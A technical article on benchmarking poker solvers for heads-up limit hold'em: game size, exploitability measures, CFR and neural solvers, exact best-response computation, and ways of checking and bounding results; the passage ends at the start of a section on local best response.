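# Benchmarking solvers on heads-up limit hold'em: exploitability, head-to-head matches and training cost

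## The game, the solvers and what is being measured

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em (HULHE) is poker for two players in which the rules fix the size of every bet and cap the number of raises. It is the smallest variant of poker that people play competitively. The Annual Computer Poker Competition opened with it in 2006, and dozens of research groups and hobbyists have since written programs for it. It appeals to them because it has luck, bluffing and hidden cards, yet is small enough for a computer to work through completely.

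Most of the strong programs come from a *solver*, software that computes a full plan for the game in advance, usually by playing against itself. In 2015 a University of Alberta group released one such plan, Cepheus. Bowling, Burch and colleagues showed in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that it is so close to perfect play that a human lifetime of hands would not reliably reveal the difference. HULHE is unusually well suited to comparing solvers because researchers can calculate exactly how much a strategy loses to the opponent that best exploits it, and they have a near-perfect strategy to compare it with. No-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, is far too large for that. Johanson (2013) counted about 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ positions in the version that the competition uses, in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*.

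### One hand of limit hold'em

Ann and Bob are playing a hand. Ann is the dealer and puts in the small blind of one chip, and Bob puts in the big blind of two. These forced bets give the players chips to compete for. Each player then receives two private cards. Ann gets the king and queen of spades, and Bob gets the nines of hearts and diamonds.

The dealer acts first in the opening round, the preflop. Ann can fold (give up the hand and the chips already in the pot), call (match Bob's two chips) or raise (match them and add another bet). Ann raises to four chips and Bob calls, so the pot holds eight. The flop, three public cards that both players can use, is Q♥ 7♣ 2♠. From here on, the player without the deal acts first. Bob checks (declines to bet). Ann, who has a pair of queens, bets two chips, and Bob calls.

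The fourth public card, the turn, is the nine of clubs, and it gives Bob three nines. Bets double to four chips for the last two rounds. Bob checks again, Ann bets four, Bob raises to eight, and Ann calls. The last public card, the river, is the three of diamonds. Bob bets four and Ann calls. Both show their cards, and the player who can make the better five-card hand from seven cards wins the pot of 36 chips. Bob wins 18 chips from Ann, or nine big blinds.

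The competition's rules, as Johanson sets them out, allow at most four bets per round. The big blind counts as the first preflop bet, so only three raises can follow it. Both players start every hand with enough chips to cover the maximum number of bets. A player can lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand, four on each of the first two rounds and eight on each of the last two.

### How big the game is

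Ann never sees Bob's private cards. All the positions that look identical from her seat form one *information set*. Because she cannot act on unseen cards, a plan for the game needs exactly one rule for each information set. Johanson counts the information sets in each round by multiplying the number of ways the cards can look from one seat by the number of betting sequences that leave a player with a decision.

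| Round | Card combinations seen from one seat | The same, with equivalent suits merged | Betting sequences that end in a decision | Information sets | Information sets, suits merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 1,326 | 169 | 8 | 10,608 | 1,352 |
| Flop | 25,989,600 | 1,286,792 | 70 | 1.82 × 10⁹ | 9.01 × 10⁷ |
| Turn | 1,221,511,200 | 55,190,538 | 630 | 7.70 × 10¹¹ | 3.48 × 10¹⁰ |
| River | 56,189,515,200 | 2,428,287,420 | 5,670 | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 1.38 × 10¹³ |

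Each entry in the betting column is the number of ways to reach that round multiplied by the number of decision points within it. The preflop has eight decision points and seven ways to end with both players still in the hand. Each later round has ten decision points, and the flop and turn each have nine ways to continue to the next round. That makes 7 × 10 = 70 sequences on the flop, 7 × 9 × 10 = 630 on the turn and 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 = 5,670 on the river. The total is 319,365,922,522,608 information sets, about 3.19 × 10¹⁴, and more than 99% are on the river.

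Many of these situations differ only in their suits. Before the flop, the ace and king of spades play exactly like the ace and king of hearts. Merging such cases loses nothing and cuts the total to 1.38 × 10¹³, the figure that matters for storing a strategy. At one byte per available action, a strategy for the merged game still takes 33 terabytes.

Published counts of *game states*, the positions as seen by someone who knows both hands, differ. Bowling and colleagues and Johanson both give 3.16 × 10¹⁷. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), give 9.17 × 10¹⁷ without showing the calculation. The smaller number leaves out finished hands, which may explain part of the gap. Adding the 5.37 × 10¹⁷ finished hands in Johanson's tables gives only 8.53 × 10¹⁷, so there must be some other difference in counting. The discrepancy matters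 little because the memory a solver needs and the guarantees on its speed depend on information sets, and the published counts of those agree.

The rules also vary slightly, which matters for comparisons. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of HULHE that allows three bets on the flop instead of four. This removes two of the nine betting sequences that lead from the flop to the turn, and with them a little over a fifth of all information sets. A strategy for the three-bet version therefore doesn't cover some positions in the four-bet version.

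### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

A *strategy* gives the probability of each legal action at every information set where a player has to act. If seat 1 plays strategy σ₁ and seat 2 plays σ₂, then u₁(σ₁, σ₂) is seat 1's average winnings per hand over all deals and the strategies' random choices. Whatever one seat wins the other loses, so u₂ = −u₁. An agent that plays matches needs a strategy for each seat because the deal alternates.

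The *best response* to σ₁, written b₂(σ₁), is the seat-2 strategy that wins the most against it. Its owner knows every probability in σ₁, though not the cards that σ₁ holds on a given hand. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone:

u₁(σ₁\*, σ₂\*) ≥ u₁(σ₁, σ₂\*) for every σ₁, and u₂(σ₁\*, σ₂\*) ≥ u₂(σ₁\*, σ₂) for every σ₂.

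A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but they all give the same average result, the *game value*, which is v₁ for seat 1 and v₂ = −v₁ for seat 2. *Student of Games* (2021) notes that the equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that a seat-1 strategy from one and a seat-2 strategy from another still form an equilibrium. On average, a player using an equilibrium strategy does at least as well as the game value for their seat against any opponent.

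*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. For one seat, Johanson and colleagues define it as

ε₁(σ₁) = v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)),

the game value minus what σ₁ earns against its best response. This formula needs v₁, which for a large game nobody knows in advance. Averaging over the two seats removes the problem, because v₁ and v₂ cancel:

ε(σ) = [u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂) + u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁))] / 2.

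In words, let a best response play against the agent from each seat, and take the mean of the winnings. An equilibrium scores zero.

Poker researchers express these quantities in thousandths of a big blind per game, or mbb/g, where a game means one hand. Some older papers write mb/g for the same unit. By a common rule of thumb, human professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/g from weaker players. Ann lost 9,000 mbb in the sample hand, which gives an idea of how much luck can affect the result of one hand.

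An agent that always folds is a useful check on exploitability calculations. It loses half a big blind as dealer and a whole one in the other seat, so its exploitability is 750 mbb/g, the figure that Johanson and colleagues report. The Cepheus solution puts the value of the dealer's seat between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. Taking the midpoint, the agent's result is about 589 mbb/g below the seat's value as dealer and 911 below it in the other seat, for the same mean of 750.

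### Average or sum

Papers disagree about whether to divide by two in the last step. The undivided sum of the two best responses' winnings is called NashConv. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a widely used library of games and learning algorithms, defines NashConv as the total that the players could gain by each switching to a best response, and exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues also average in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015), the companion paper on how the Alberta group built Cepheus. So does *RSD-Poker* (2026), which writes out the conversion. Brown and colleagues report the sum and say so in a footnote. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses "exploitability" to mean the sum for a two-player game.

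A summed figure is twice the averaged one, but it is easy to miss that a conversion is needed. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on reproducing earlier results, first had to put the figures on a common scale because the original papers could be using either measure. Brown and colleagues report 37 mbb/g for their own solver in flop hold'em, a cut-down HULHE that ends after the second betting round, and a footnote gives 37 mbb/g for a rival method in the toy game Leduc hold'em. The first number is a sum and the second an average, so on a common scale the second is twice the first, even before allowing for the difference between the games.

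When a paper does not say whether it averages or sums exploitability over the two seats, its other numbers sometimes make this clear. Cepheus has a reported exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. A dealer who plays Cepheus's strategy wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average, and a dealer who plays against it wins at most 89.7. The difference between these bounds equals the sum of the two seats' exploitabilities. It is about 2.0, twice 0.986, so the reported figure must be an average. The distinction matters here because the Alberta group set the threshold for "essentially solved" at 1 mbb/g, which the summed figure would have exceeded.

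A paper may also report a quantity with a similar name, the regret against a solver's estimate of the best action in individual positions. *RSD-Poker* distinguishes this as "solver regret". It estimates how much value single decisions lose, and multiplying or dividing it by two does not give the exploitability of a whole strategy.

### How solvers find a strategy

Nearly all of them use some form of *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), an algorithm that dates from 2007. Two strategies play each other over and over. After each pass, the algorithm goes to an information set and works out, for each action, how much more the player would have won by always taking that action there instead of following the current strategy. It weights the answer by the chance that the cards and the opponent would have brought play to that point, had the player been trying to get there; this is the "counterfactual"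 part. The running total for an action is its *regret*. On the next pass the player picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

probability of action a = R⁺(a) / (sum of R⁺ over all actions), where R⁺ is the regret, or zero if the regret is negative.

If the accumulated regrets are −3 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising, the next strategy never folds, calls a quarter of the time and raises otherwise. The strategies can fluctuate from pass to pass, but their average approaches an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of passes. If neither seat's total regret exceeds ε per pass, the exploitability of the average strategies, averaged over the two seats, is at most ε. CFR+, the variant that produced Cepheus, resets negative regrets to zero after every pass, so folding in this example would come back into use as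 soon as a pass favoured it, whereas under plain CFR its regret would first have to climb back from −3.

Plain CFR stores two numbers for every action at every information set. Johanson calculates that this takes 523 terabytes of memory for HULHE with suits merged. For years, researchers got around this with *abstraction*. They built a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical, solved it, and played its solution in the real game. Brown and colleagues, for instance, made three abstractions of HULHE that sorted its more than 10¹⁴ decisions into 3.3 million, 33 million and 330 million groups. Merging suits is a lossless abstraction, so its solution carries over to the real game without error. Grouping a pair of nines with a pair of tens is lossy, because the solver must then play both the same way.

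A solver can get its exploitability close to zero in the abstract game and still be quite beatable in the full one. Johanson and colleagues found that over a long CFR run, exploitability in the full game fell quickly, then slowly rose again while exploitability in the abstract game kept falling. They compare this to overfitting. An exploitability figure for an abstraction-based solver therefore means little unless you know which game it refers to. Designing the groups also takes a good deal of poker knowledge, and work continues on methods that don't need it, as in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026).

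A *neural solver* replaces the table with neural networks. Brown and colleagues' Deep CFR plays through a sample of hands on each iteration and records the regrets at the information sets it reaches. It then trains a network to predict regrets from the cards and the betting so far. The next iteration's strategy comes from those predictions, even at information sets the samples never reached. A second network learns the average strategy, which is the one used in play. For flop hold'em, which has over a billion information sets, the network has 98,948 parameters. The network learns which situations are alike, so nobody has to group them by hand. However, its predictions contain errors, and Brown and colleagues' bound on Deep CFR's regret includes a term that depends on how well the network fits its data and does not go away with more iterations.

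### A worked example with three cards

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) describes a game small enough to solve on paper. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and gets one card. Player 1 checks or bets one chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls or folds. If player 1 checks, player 2 checks or bets one chip. If both check, the player with the higher card wins the other's ante. If player 2 bets, player 1 calls or folds.

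Player 2 has a single equilibrium strategy. With the king, player 2 bets or calls at every chance. With the queen, player 2 checks if possible and calls a bet one time in three. With the jack, player 2 folds to any bet, but bluffs one time in three after a check. Player 1 has a family of equilibrium strategies, one for each probability γ of betting the king. Player 1 bets the jack with probability α = γ/3, and always checks the queen, then calls a bet with probability β = γ/3 + 1/3. After checking, player 1 folds the jack to a bet and calls with the king. Whatever γ is, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per game.

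Suppose player 2 is timid, and bets and calls only with the king. Player 1's best response is to bluff with every jack, since a queen always folds, and to check the queen and fold it to a bet, since only a king bets. With the king, player 1 can bet or check with the same result, because player 2 will never call. The table gives player 1's winnings against the timid player on each of the six equally likely deals, first for this best response and then for an equilibrium strategy.

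| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Best response wins | Equilibrium strategy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | +1 | 2α − 1 |
| Jack | King | −2 | −1 − α |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | King | −1 | −1 − β |
| King | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| King | Queen | +1 | +1 |
| Sum of six deals | | +1 | α − β |

The best response wins 1/6 of a chip per game against the timid strategy. Player 2 should be winning 1/18, so the timid strategy is exploitable for 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9 of a chip, which is very poor for a game with a one-chip ante. That figure is for one seat. If the agent plays an equilibrium strategy in the other seat, its exploitability is 1/9 averaged over the two seats or 2/9 summed.

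The result in the last column is different. In every equilibrium β is 1/3 larger than α, so the sum is −1/3 and player 1 gets −1/18 per game. The timid player therefore earns the full value of the game against any equilibrium opponent and, over a million games, would look like a perfect player. An equilibrium player also sometimes checks a jack or folds a queen to a bet, and the timid player's mistake is doing so every time. Against an equilibrium opponent, player 2 does equally well with either action in these situations, so the opponent gains nothing from the wrong frequency.

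A second flawed player 2 follows the equilibrium strategy except that it calls a bet with the jack one time in ten. That call never wins and loses an extra chip whenever player 1 has bet a king, so a best response bets every king and gains 1/60 of a chip per game. This player's exploitability is about one-thirteenth of the timid player's. But against the equilibrium opponent who always bets the king (γ = 1), the timid player earns more, 10/180 of a chip per game compared with 7/180. Against the equilibrium opponent who never bets the king (γ = 0), the two tie. Results against a perfect opponent therefore depend on which equilibrium strategy it plays, because these strategies profit from different errors.

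The strategy that beats the timid player isn't good in general either. A player 1 who bluffs every jack, bets every king and gives up every queen loses half a chip per game to a player 2 who knows the strategy. That makes it exploitable for 4/9 of a chip per game, twice as much as the timid player's strategy.

A benchmark of a HULHE solver can measure three different things. Exploitability measures how close the solver's strategy is to equilibrium, without reference to any actual opponent. Only playing hands against particular agents shows how well the strategy does against them. Neither result measures the computation needed to produce the strategy, which for many purposes matters most. Cepheus took 900 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), and an algorithm that reached an exploitability of 40 mbb/g overnight on one machine could well be the more useful discovery.

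## Computing exploitability exactly on the full game

Until 2011 nobody had measured the exploitability of a serious HULHE program. Researchers entered their agents in competitions and hoped that the winners were also getting closer to equilibrium. Measuring exploitability requires computing a best response, which seemed to require visiting every position in the game. Johanson and colleagues then found a way to organise the calculation so that it takes about a day on 72 processors and is exact apart from rounding. Bowling and colleagues used the same method to confirm Cepheus's exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

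### The ordinary tree walk

Suppose Bob has a complete copy of Ann's strategy and wants the best response to it. A program fixes Bob's cards and works through every way the play could go, keeping a list of *reach probabilities*, one for each hand Ann might hold. A hand's reach probability is the probability that Ann is dealt it and then plays it in the way that leads to the current position. Each time Ann acts, the program multiplies each hand's reach probability by the probability that she takes that action with that hand.

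When the hand ends, the program multiplies Bob's result against each of Ann's hands by that hand's reach probability and adds up the products. It then works backwards, and where Bob had a choice, it keeps the action with the largest total. Where Ann acted or the dealer turned a card, it adds the branches together, because the reach probabilities already account for how likely each branch is. The total at the start of the game is what the best response wins from Bob's seat. The program then does the same for the other seat and averages the two results.

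The program has to add up the value of each of Bob's actions over all of Ann's possible hands before choosing his best action. If it chose the best action separately against each hand, Bob would be playing as if he could see her cards, and the computed exploitability would be far too high.

This walk visits each game state once. Johanson and colleagues count 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, so at three billion states a second it would take 306 million seconds, or 9.7 years. With the smaller published count of 3.16 × 10¹⁷, it would take 3.3 years, which is still far too long for testing one strategy.

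### Walking the public tree

The ordinary walk repeats a lot of work. Ann can't see Bob's cards, so her reach probabilities after a given series of bets are the same whatever he holds, but the walk looks them up again for each of his hands.

The accelerated method walks through *public states* instead. A public state is the information visible to everyone, which in poker means the betting and the public cards. The program visits each public state once and evaluates all of Bob's possible hands together. It passes forward a list of Ann's reach probabilities and returns a list of values, one for each hand Bob might hold. At Bob's decisions, it keeps the highest action value for each hand.

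Kuhn's three-card game shows the whole procedure. We look for player 1's best response to the timid player 2, who bets and calls only with the king. The table gives player 1's winnings in sixths of a chip, since each of the six deals has probability 1/6. The fifth column assumes that player 1 folds or calls, whichever loses fewer chips.

| Player 1's card | Bet, opponent folds | Bet, opponent calls | Check, opponent checks | Check, opponent bets | Total for betting | Total for checking | Larger total |
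|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | +1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 (bet) |
| Queen | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 (check) |
| King | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 (either) |

The last column adds up to one sixth of a chip per game, which matches the deal-by-deal calculation. The program looked up player 2's strategy six times, once for each card after a bet and once for each card after a check. The ordinary walk would have made 12 look-ups because it repeats them for each of player 1's cards.

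In hold'em a player can have up to 1,326 different hands in one public state, so up to 1,325 of every 1,326 look-ups are repeats. Look-ups can be the slowest part of the computation, since the strategy may fill many gigabytes of disk. Johanson and colleagues estimate that the change made their program about 110 times faster in practice. In *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson (2016) traces several later solving algorithms to this walk, including CFR+, the algorithm behind Cepheus.

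### Scoring showdowns by rank

At a showdown the program needs the value of each of Bob's hands against all of Ann's. With five public cards on the table, the remaining 47 cards make 1,081 possible hands for each player. The obvious method compares every pair, which takes well over a million comparisons for a single showdown. Zinkevich and Waugh saw that the program could sort the hands by strength instead, because a hand's value depends only on the total reach probability of the hands it beats and of the hands that beat it.

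We return to the river of Ann and Bob's hand, where the board is Q♥ 7♣ 2♠ 9♣ 3♦ and each player has put 18 chips in the pot. We assume that Ann's strategy could have reached this point with only six hands, with the invented reach probabilities in the table, and that Bob could hold any of the same six.

| Bob's hand, weakest first | What it makes | Ann's reach probability for the same hand | Total of weaker hands | Total of stronger hands | Weaker, without shared cards | Stronger, without shared cards | Difference |
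|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A♠ J♠ | Ace high | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| K♠ Q♠ | Two queens, king next | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| K♦ Q♦ | Two queens, king next | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| A♠ Q♠ | Two queens, ace next | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 9♥ 9♦ | Three nines | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.30 |
| Q♠ Q♦ | Three queens | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |

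The program fills in the two plain totals in a single pass. The weaker total starts at 0 and the stronger total at 0.60. At each step, the program takes the next hand and any that tie with it, and subtracts their probability from the stronger total. It records both totals for those hands, then adds their probability to the weaker total. The two king-queen hands tie, so the program processes them together and neither counts as beating the other.

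Those totals ignore that two players can't hold the same card. If Bob has K♠ Q♠, Ann can't have A♠ Q♠ or Q♠ Q♦. Both are in the stronger total, so the program subtracts their 0.30 from 0.40, which leaves 0.10. It can do this without looking at pairs of hands by keeping a separate running total for each card in the deck. Bob's K♠ Q♠ then breaks even. The uncorrected totals would have put it 0.30 behind, an error of 2.7 big blinds because each player has nine in the pot.

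Subtracting the totals for both of Bob's cards removes one hand twice, the one that contains both cards. The program adds it back once, by the inclusion-exclusion principle. At a showdown this hand ties with Bob's, so it appears in neither total and needs no correction. The correction matters when Ann folds, because then all her possible hands count. Bob's K♠ Q♠ wins the pot with weight 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.25. The two subtractions are for hands with the K♠ and hands with the Q♠. Without the last term, the weight would be 0.20.

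The program sorts the hands only once for each set of five public cards and reuses the order for every betting sequence that ends with those cards. Johanson and colleagues found that the sorted version ran 7.7 times as fast as the pairwise one. This speedup is much smaller than the reduction in steps would suggest, probably because each step of the sorted version involves more work than a simple comparison.

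### Merging suits and splitting up the work

Merging equivalent suits saves time here as well as memory. The flop Q♥ 7♣ 2♠ is one of 24 equivalent flops, so the program evaluates one and counts its result 24 times. Doing this throughout the game makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller.

The shortcut is valid only if the agent's strategy also treats equivalent suits identically. Strategies from most abstractions do, because their designers merge equivalent suits first. But a neural network that takes raw cards as input may play the ace and king of spades slightly differently from the ace and king of hearts, and the shortcut would then give the exploitability of a slightly different agent. Converting the cards to a standard choice of suits before they reach the network, both in the evaluation and in real play, fixes this.

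The last saving comes from running parts of the calculation in parallel. Seven preflop betting sequences lead to a flop, and 1,755 different flops remain after merging suits, which makes 12,285 subgames for each seat and 24,570 in all. Each subgame takes only Ann's reach probabilities at its start and returns only values for Bob's hands, so the subgames can run independently. They took about 4.5 minutes each on average, and the full set took 76 CPU-days. With 72 processors, the job took just over a day. Combining the results at the top of the tree took less than a minute.

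Tammelin and colleagues later used the same kind of split to build Cepheus. They cut the game after the flop betting, which gave 63 betting sequences for each of the 1,755 flops, or 110,565 subgames. Each subgame took at most 2,352 probabilities as input and returned the same number of values. Each pass through the game generated only about 2 GiB of network traffic, so they could spread the work over 200 machines with almost no overhead.

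### How expensive the calculation is now

An exact evaluation takes 76 CPU-days, which is less computation than one pass of the algorithm that produced Cepheus. Each pass took 61 minutes on 4,800 cores, or about 200 core-days, and the full run had 1,579 passes. The comparison is rough because the processors were different, but anyone with enough computing power to solve the whole game also has enough to evaluate the result. Johanson and colleagues evaluated more than three dozen strategies in their first paper, using ten CPU-years in total.

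For a strategy from a small abstraction, computing exploitability can easily take more computation than solving did. But a single server with 128 cores would finish in about 14 hours, even if each core were no faster than a 2011 core.

A GPU could probably do much better, because the public tree walk mostly repeats the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers. So far, published GPU work has concentrated on solving much smaller games. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reformulates CFR as matrix operations that a GPU can run. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) converts a game into flat arrays once, then repeats a fixed sequence of operations on them. Li and Huang's solver runs 30 to 80 times faster than the fastest earlier one on the same GPU. It includes an exploitability evaluator that uses the same arrays, which they describe as a generic analogue of the 2011 method.

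The largest game that Li and Huang report has 36 million states, and HULHE is almost nine billion times bigger. Their program stores every position individually at about 570 bytes each, so HULHE would need more than 10²⁰ bytes. An evaluator for the full game would have to work through the public tree one flop at a time, as the 2011 program did, and use the GPU inside each subgame. Building one looks manageable and would be useful to anyone comparing many solvers on HULHE.

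### Which agents it can evaluate

The method needs a fixed strategy whose probabilities can be looked up at every information set. Many agents can't provide this. An agent that adapts to its opponent during a match has no single strategy to evaluate, although its owner could freeze it at some point and test that version. Outsiders usually can't run the calculation either, because it needs the agent's full set of probabilities, not just its moves in particular hands. Johanson needed help from the people who wrote the 2010 competition agents to evaluate them.

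An agent can also be too slow to evaluate exactly. PsOpti4, a 2003 program from the University of Alberta, was the first HULHE agent based on game theory. Bowling and colleagues list no exploitability for it because it acts too slowly for the calculation to be practical. For the same reason, they shortened its match against Cepheus from two million hands to 40,000. The problem is worse for an agent that runs a new search at every decision. At one second per decision, covering 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets would take more than 400,000 years.

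Neural policies fall somewhere in between. A table lookup takes almost no time, but a network has to compute the action probabilities once for each information set in the public tree walk. The total time depends on how many information sets the network can process per second.

| Information sets per second | Suits merged (1.38 × 10¹³) | Suits not merged (3.19 × 10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.4 years | 101 years |
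| 10 million | 16 days | 1 year |
| 1 billion | 3.8 hours | 3.7 days |

Ten million evaluations a second is an assumed rate, but a reasonable one for a small network on one GPU. The Deep CFR network has about 100,000 parameters, so each evaluation takes roughly 200,000 arithmetic operations. Ten million evaluations take two trillion operations, about a tenth of what an Nvidia A100 can theoretically do in a second. A network 100 times larger would run at about the speed in the first row. These times cover only the network evaluations, not the rest of the tree walk.

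Sixteen GPU-days is practical for a final result, and the work divides easily among several GPUs, but it is too slow for plotting exploitability every few hours during training. The table also assumes that the program never queries the network twice for the same information set. An ordinary tree walk would make up to 1,326 times as many queries, which could turn 16 days into more than 50 years. The same network would need only a few minutes for flop hold'em, which has about a billion information sets.

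Even with a fast agent, a game can be too big to compute exploitability exactly. Lisý and Bowling note in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that this is true of heads-up no-limit hold'em, so researchers use approximate methods for that game. These methods can also help with slow agents in HULHE.

### Checking an implementation

A program this intricate can be wrong and still produce a believable number. Small games are the best place to start testing, because a program can try every strategy and see whether any beats the computed best response. Kuhn's game has known answers, including the one-sixth of a chip against the timid player. Li and Huang test their evaluator against a simple recursive program, which they check by trying every strategy in small games. They also add cases that can be worked out on paper.

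The sorted showdown code should be tested separately, by checking that it gives the same values as the slow pairwise version for a few thousand random sets of public cards and reach probabilities. It is not enough to give both players the same reach probabilities, weight each hand's value by its probability and check that the total is zero. The example above passes that check, but it would also pass with the plain totals, which ignore shared cards, and this is the most likely bug.

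Johanson and colleagues published the full-game exploitability of several agents that take only a few lines of code to write. A new implementation should match these numbers. The random agent's figure comes from the slides for their 2011 talk.

| Agent | Exploitability (mbb/g) | What a match helps to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 750 | Blinds, seats and the averaging |
| Always calls | 1,163.48 | Showdowns and shared cards |
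| Calls or raises, 50% each | 2,406.55 | Reach probabilities for mixed play |
| Picks actions uniformly at random | 3,466.32 | The same, with folding |
| Always raises | 3,697.69 | Bet sizes and the cap on raises |

The always-fold figure is easy to derive by hand, but a program with broken showdown code can still get it right, because no hand against that agent reaches a showdown. Always-call is a much harder test because the agent never folds, so nearly every hand goes to the end. The agent also never raises, so its opponent can make at most one bet per round and the cap on raises has no effect. A program that uses the variant with three bets on the flop should therefore still get 1,163.48 for always-call, but a different figure for always-raise. A mismatch on always-raise alone suggests that the rules differ.

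A member of the Two Plus Two poker forum also calculated the value of always-raise independently in 2007, and the result agrees once converted to the same units. The conversion is easy to get wrong. Some older papers count in thousandths of a small bet, the fixed bet on the first two rounds. In limit hold'em a small bet equals one big blind, so those figures need no change, but figures in big bets, the unit for the last two rounds, need doubling. The random agent's figure also depends on small conventions, such as whether it ever folds when it could check for free, so it is a less reliable test than always-call or always-raise.

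Another check, which works for any agent, is to have the best-response program save the strategy it finds, at least for part of the game, and play it against the agent. Over enough hands, the strategy's average winnings should approach the calculated value. If some other opponent's win rate over both seats is significantly higher than the agent's exploitability, either the calculation or the match is wrong.

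Researchers should run all these tests on a saved strategy. Li and Huang ran the same solving job 20 times on a small part of a no-limit hand, and in four runs the exploitability differed from the rest by about 0.6%. They traced the difference to the order in which the GPU added numbers. Two evaluators that each train their own copy of a strategy could therefore disagree even if both are correct.

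### Reading the number

An exact exploitability figure has no sampling error, because the calculation covers every deal. The 50 mbb/g that professionals aim to win gives a rough sense of scale, but they play without a copy of their opponents' strategies. A best response is computed from the opponent's full strategy and never makes a mistake, so it can win much more than a human would. The least exploitable agent in Johanson and colleagues' study could lose 135 mbb/g to a best response, but they thought it unlikely that an opponent without the agent's full strategy could win that much.

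Always folding has an exploitability of 750 mbb/g, which is a useful upper reference point. A strategy with a higher exploitability, such as always-call or always-raise, has a worse guarantee than folding every hand, although always-call still wins 750 mbb/g against always-fold. A solver that has just started training can also be above 750, and getting below that level shows only that it has begun to learn. Between 750 and 50, exploitability is a good way to track progress. Below 50, even a perfectly informed opponent wins less than professionals aim for.

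## Bounding exploitability when the exact calculation is too expensive

Exploitability in HULHE is impractical to calculate exactly for an agent that runs a new search at every decision. Its developers can instead calculate it exactly in a smaller game and hope that the result also holds in HULHE, or they can build an *exploiter* for HULHE itself, an opponent designed only to beat this one agent. The exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because a true best response would win at least as much. Large winnings therefore prove that the agent is weak, but small winnings don't show that it is strong, since the exploiter may be weak.

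### Measuring exactly in a smaller game

The most common stand-in is Leduc hold'em, which has a six-card deck, one private card each, one public card and two betting rounds. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), a test of language models in games with hidden information, lists 936 information sets for Leduc, 12 for Kuhn's game and 24,576 for Liar's Dice with one die per player. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact exploitability for one of the larger stand-ins, a version of Dark Hex, a board game in which the players can't see each other's stones. The table shows how long one machine would need to write out the strategy of an agent that takes a second per decision.

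| Game | Information sets | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn's game | 12 | 12 seconds |
| Leduc hold'em | 936 | 16 minutes |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | 24,576 | 7 hours |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 2.7 × 10⁷ | 10 months |
| Flop hold'em, suits merged | 9.0 × 10⁷ | 3 years |
| HULHE, suits merged | 1.38 × 10¹³ | 437,000 years |

The exact calculation takes minutes for a fast neural policy in every row but the last. For a slow agent, the practical limit is around 100,000 information sets, which take 28 hours. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares search programs written by a language model in more than 400 games, but measures exploitability in only three: Kuhn poker, Leduc and Liar's Dice.

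Flop hold'em (FHP) is the closest substitute for HULHE because it keeps the full deck and the first two betting rounds, but it leaves out most of the game. With suits merged, the preflop and flop contain only about one in 153,000 of HULHE's information sets. No cards come after the flop in FHP, so a player with four cards to a flush has a weak hand. In HULHE the same hand becomes a flush by the river about a third of the time, and much of the skill is in deciding how much to pay for that chance. A player can also lose at most eight big blinds in a hand of FHP, compared with 24 in HULHE, so reaching 40 mbb/g is not the same achievement in both games.

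The ranking of algorithms can also change with the size of the game. Yu and colleagues replaced the update rule in R-NaD, an existing learning algorithm, with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used general method for training neural policies by trial and error. The change could make results worse in the smallest games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, but made them much better in larger games, so testing only on Leduc would have favored the original rule.

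A coarser copy of the same game can also mislead. Naboulsi (2026), in *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?*, solved a takeover auction with 7, 9 and 13 possible prices. When the first bidder owned no shares beforehand, the versions with 9 and 13 prices had some solutions in which the rival gave up a third of the time after the opening bid and others in which the rival almost never gave up. With 7 prices, the second kind never appeared. The smallest version was also harder to solve than the middle one, with 6 of 18 attempts reaching the required accuracy compared with 11 of 18. This auction isn't zero-sum, so the details won't carry over to poker, but shrinking a poker game carries the same risk of removing the behaviour that matters.

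Small games are still excellent for finding bugs, and testing on several sizes of game is better than testing on one. If a solver's lead over another shrinks steadily from Leduc to FHP, there is little reason to expect it to hold in HULHE.

### One decision by local best response

Lisý and Bowling devised *local best response* (LBR) for no-limit hold'em. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes it as a small search tree that uses a simple poker rule to value the positions at the end. LBR works unchanged in limit hold'em.

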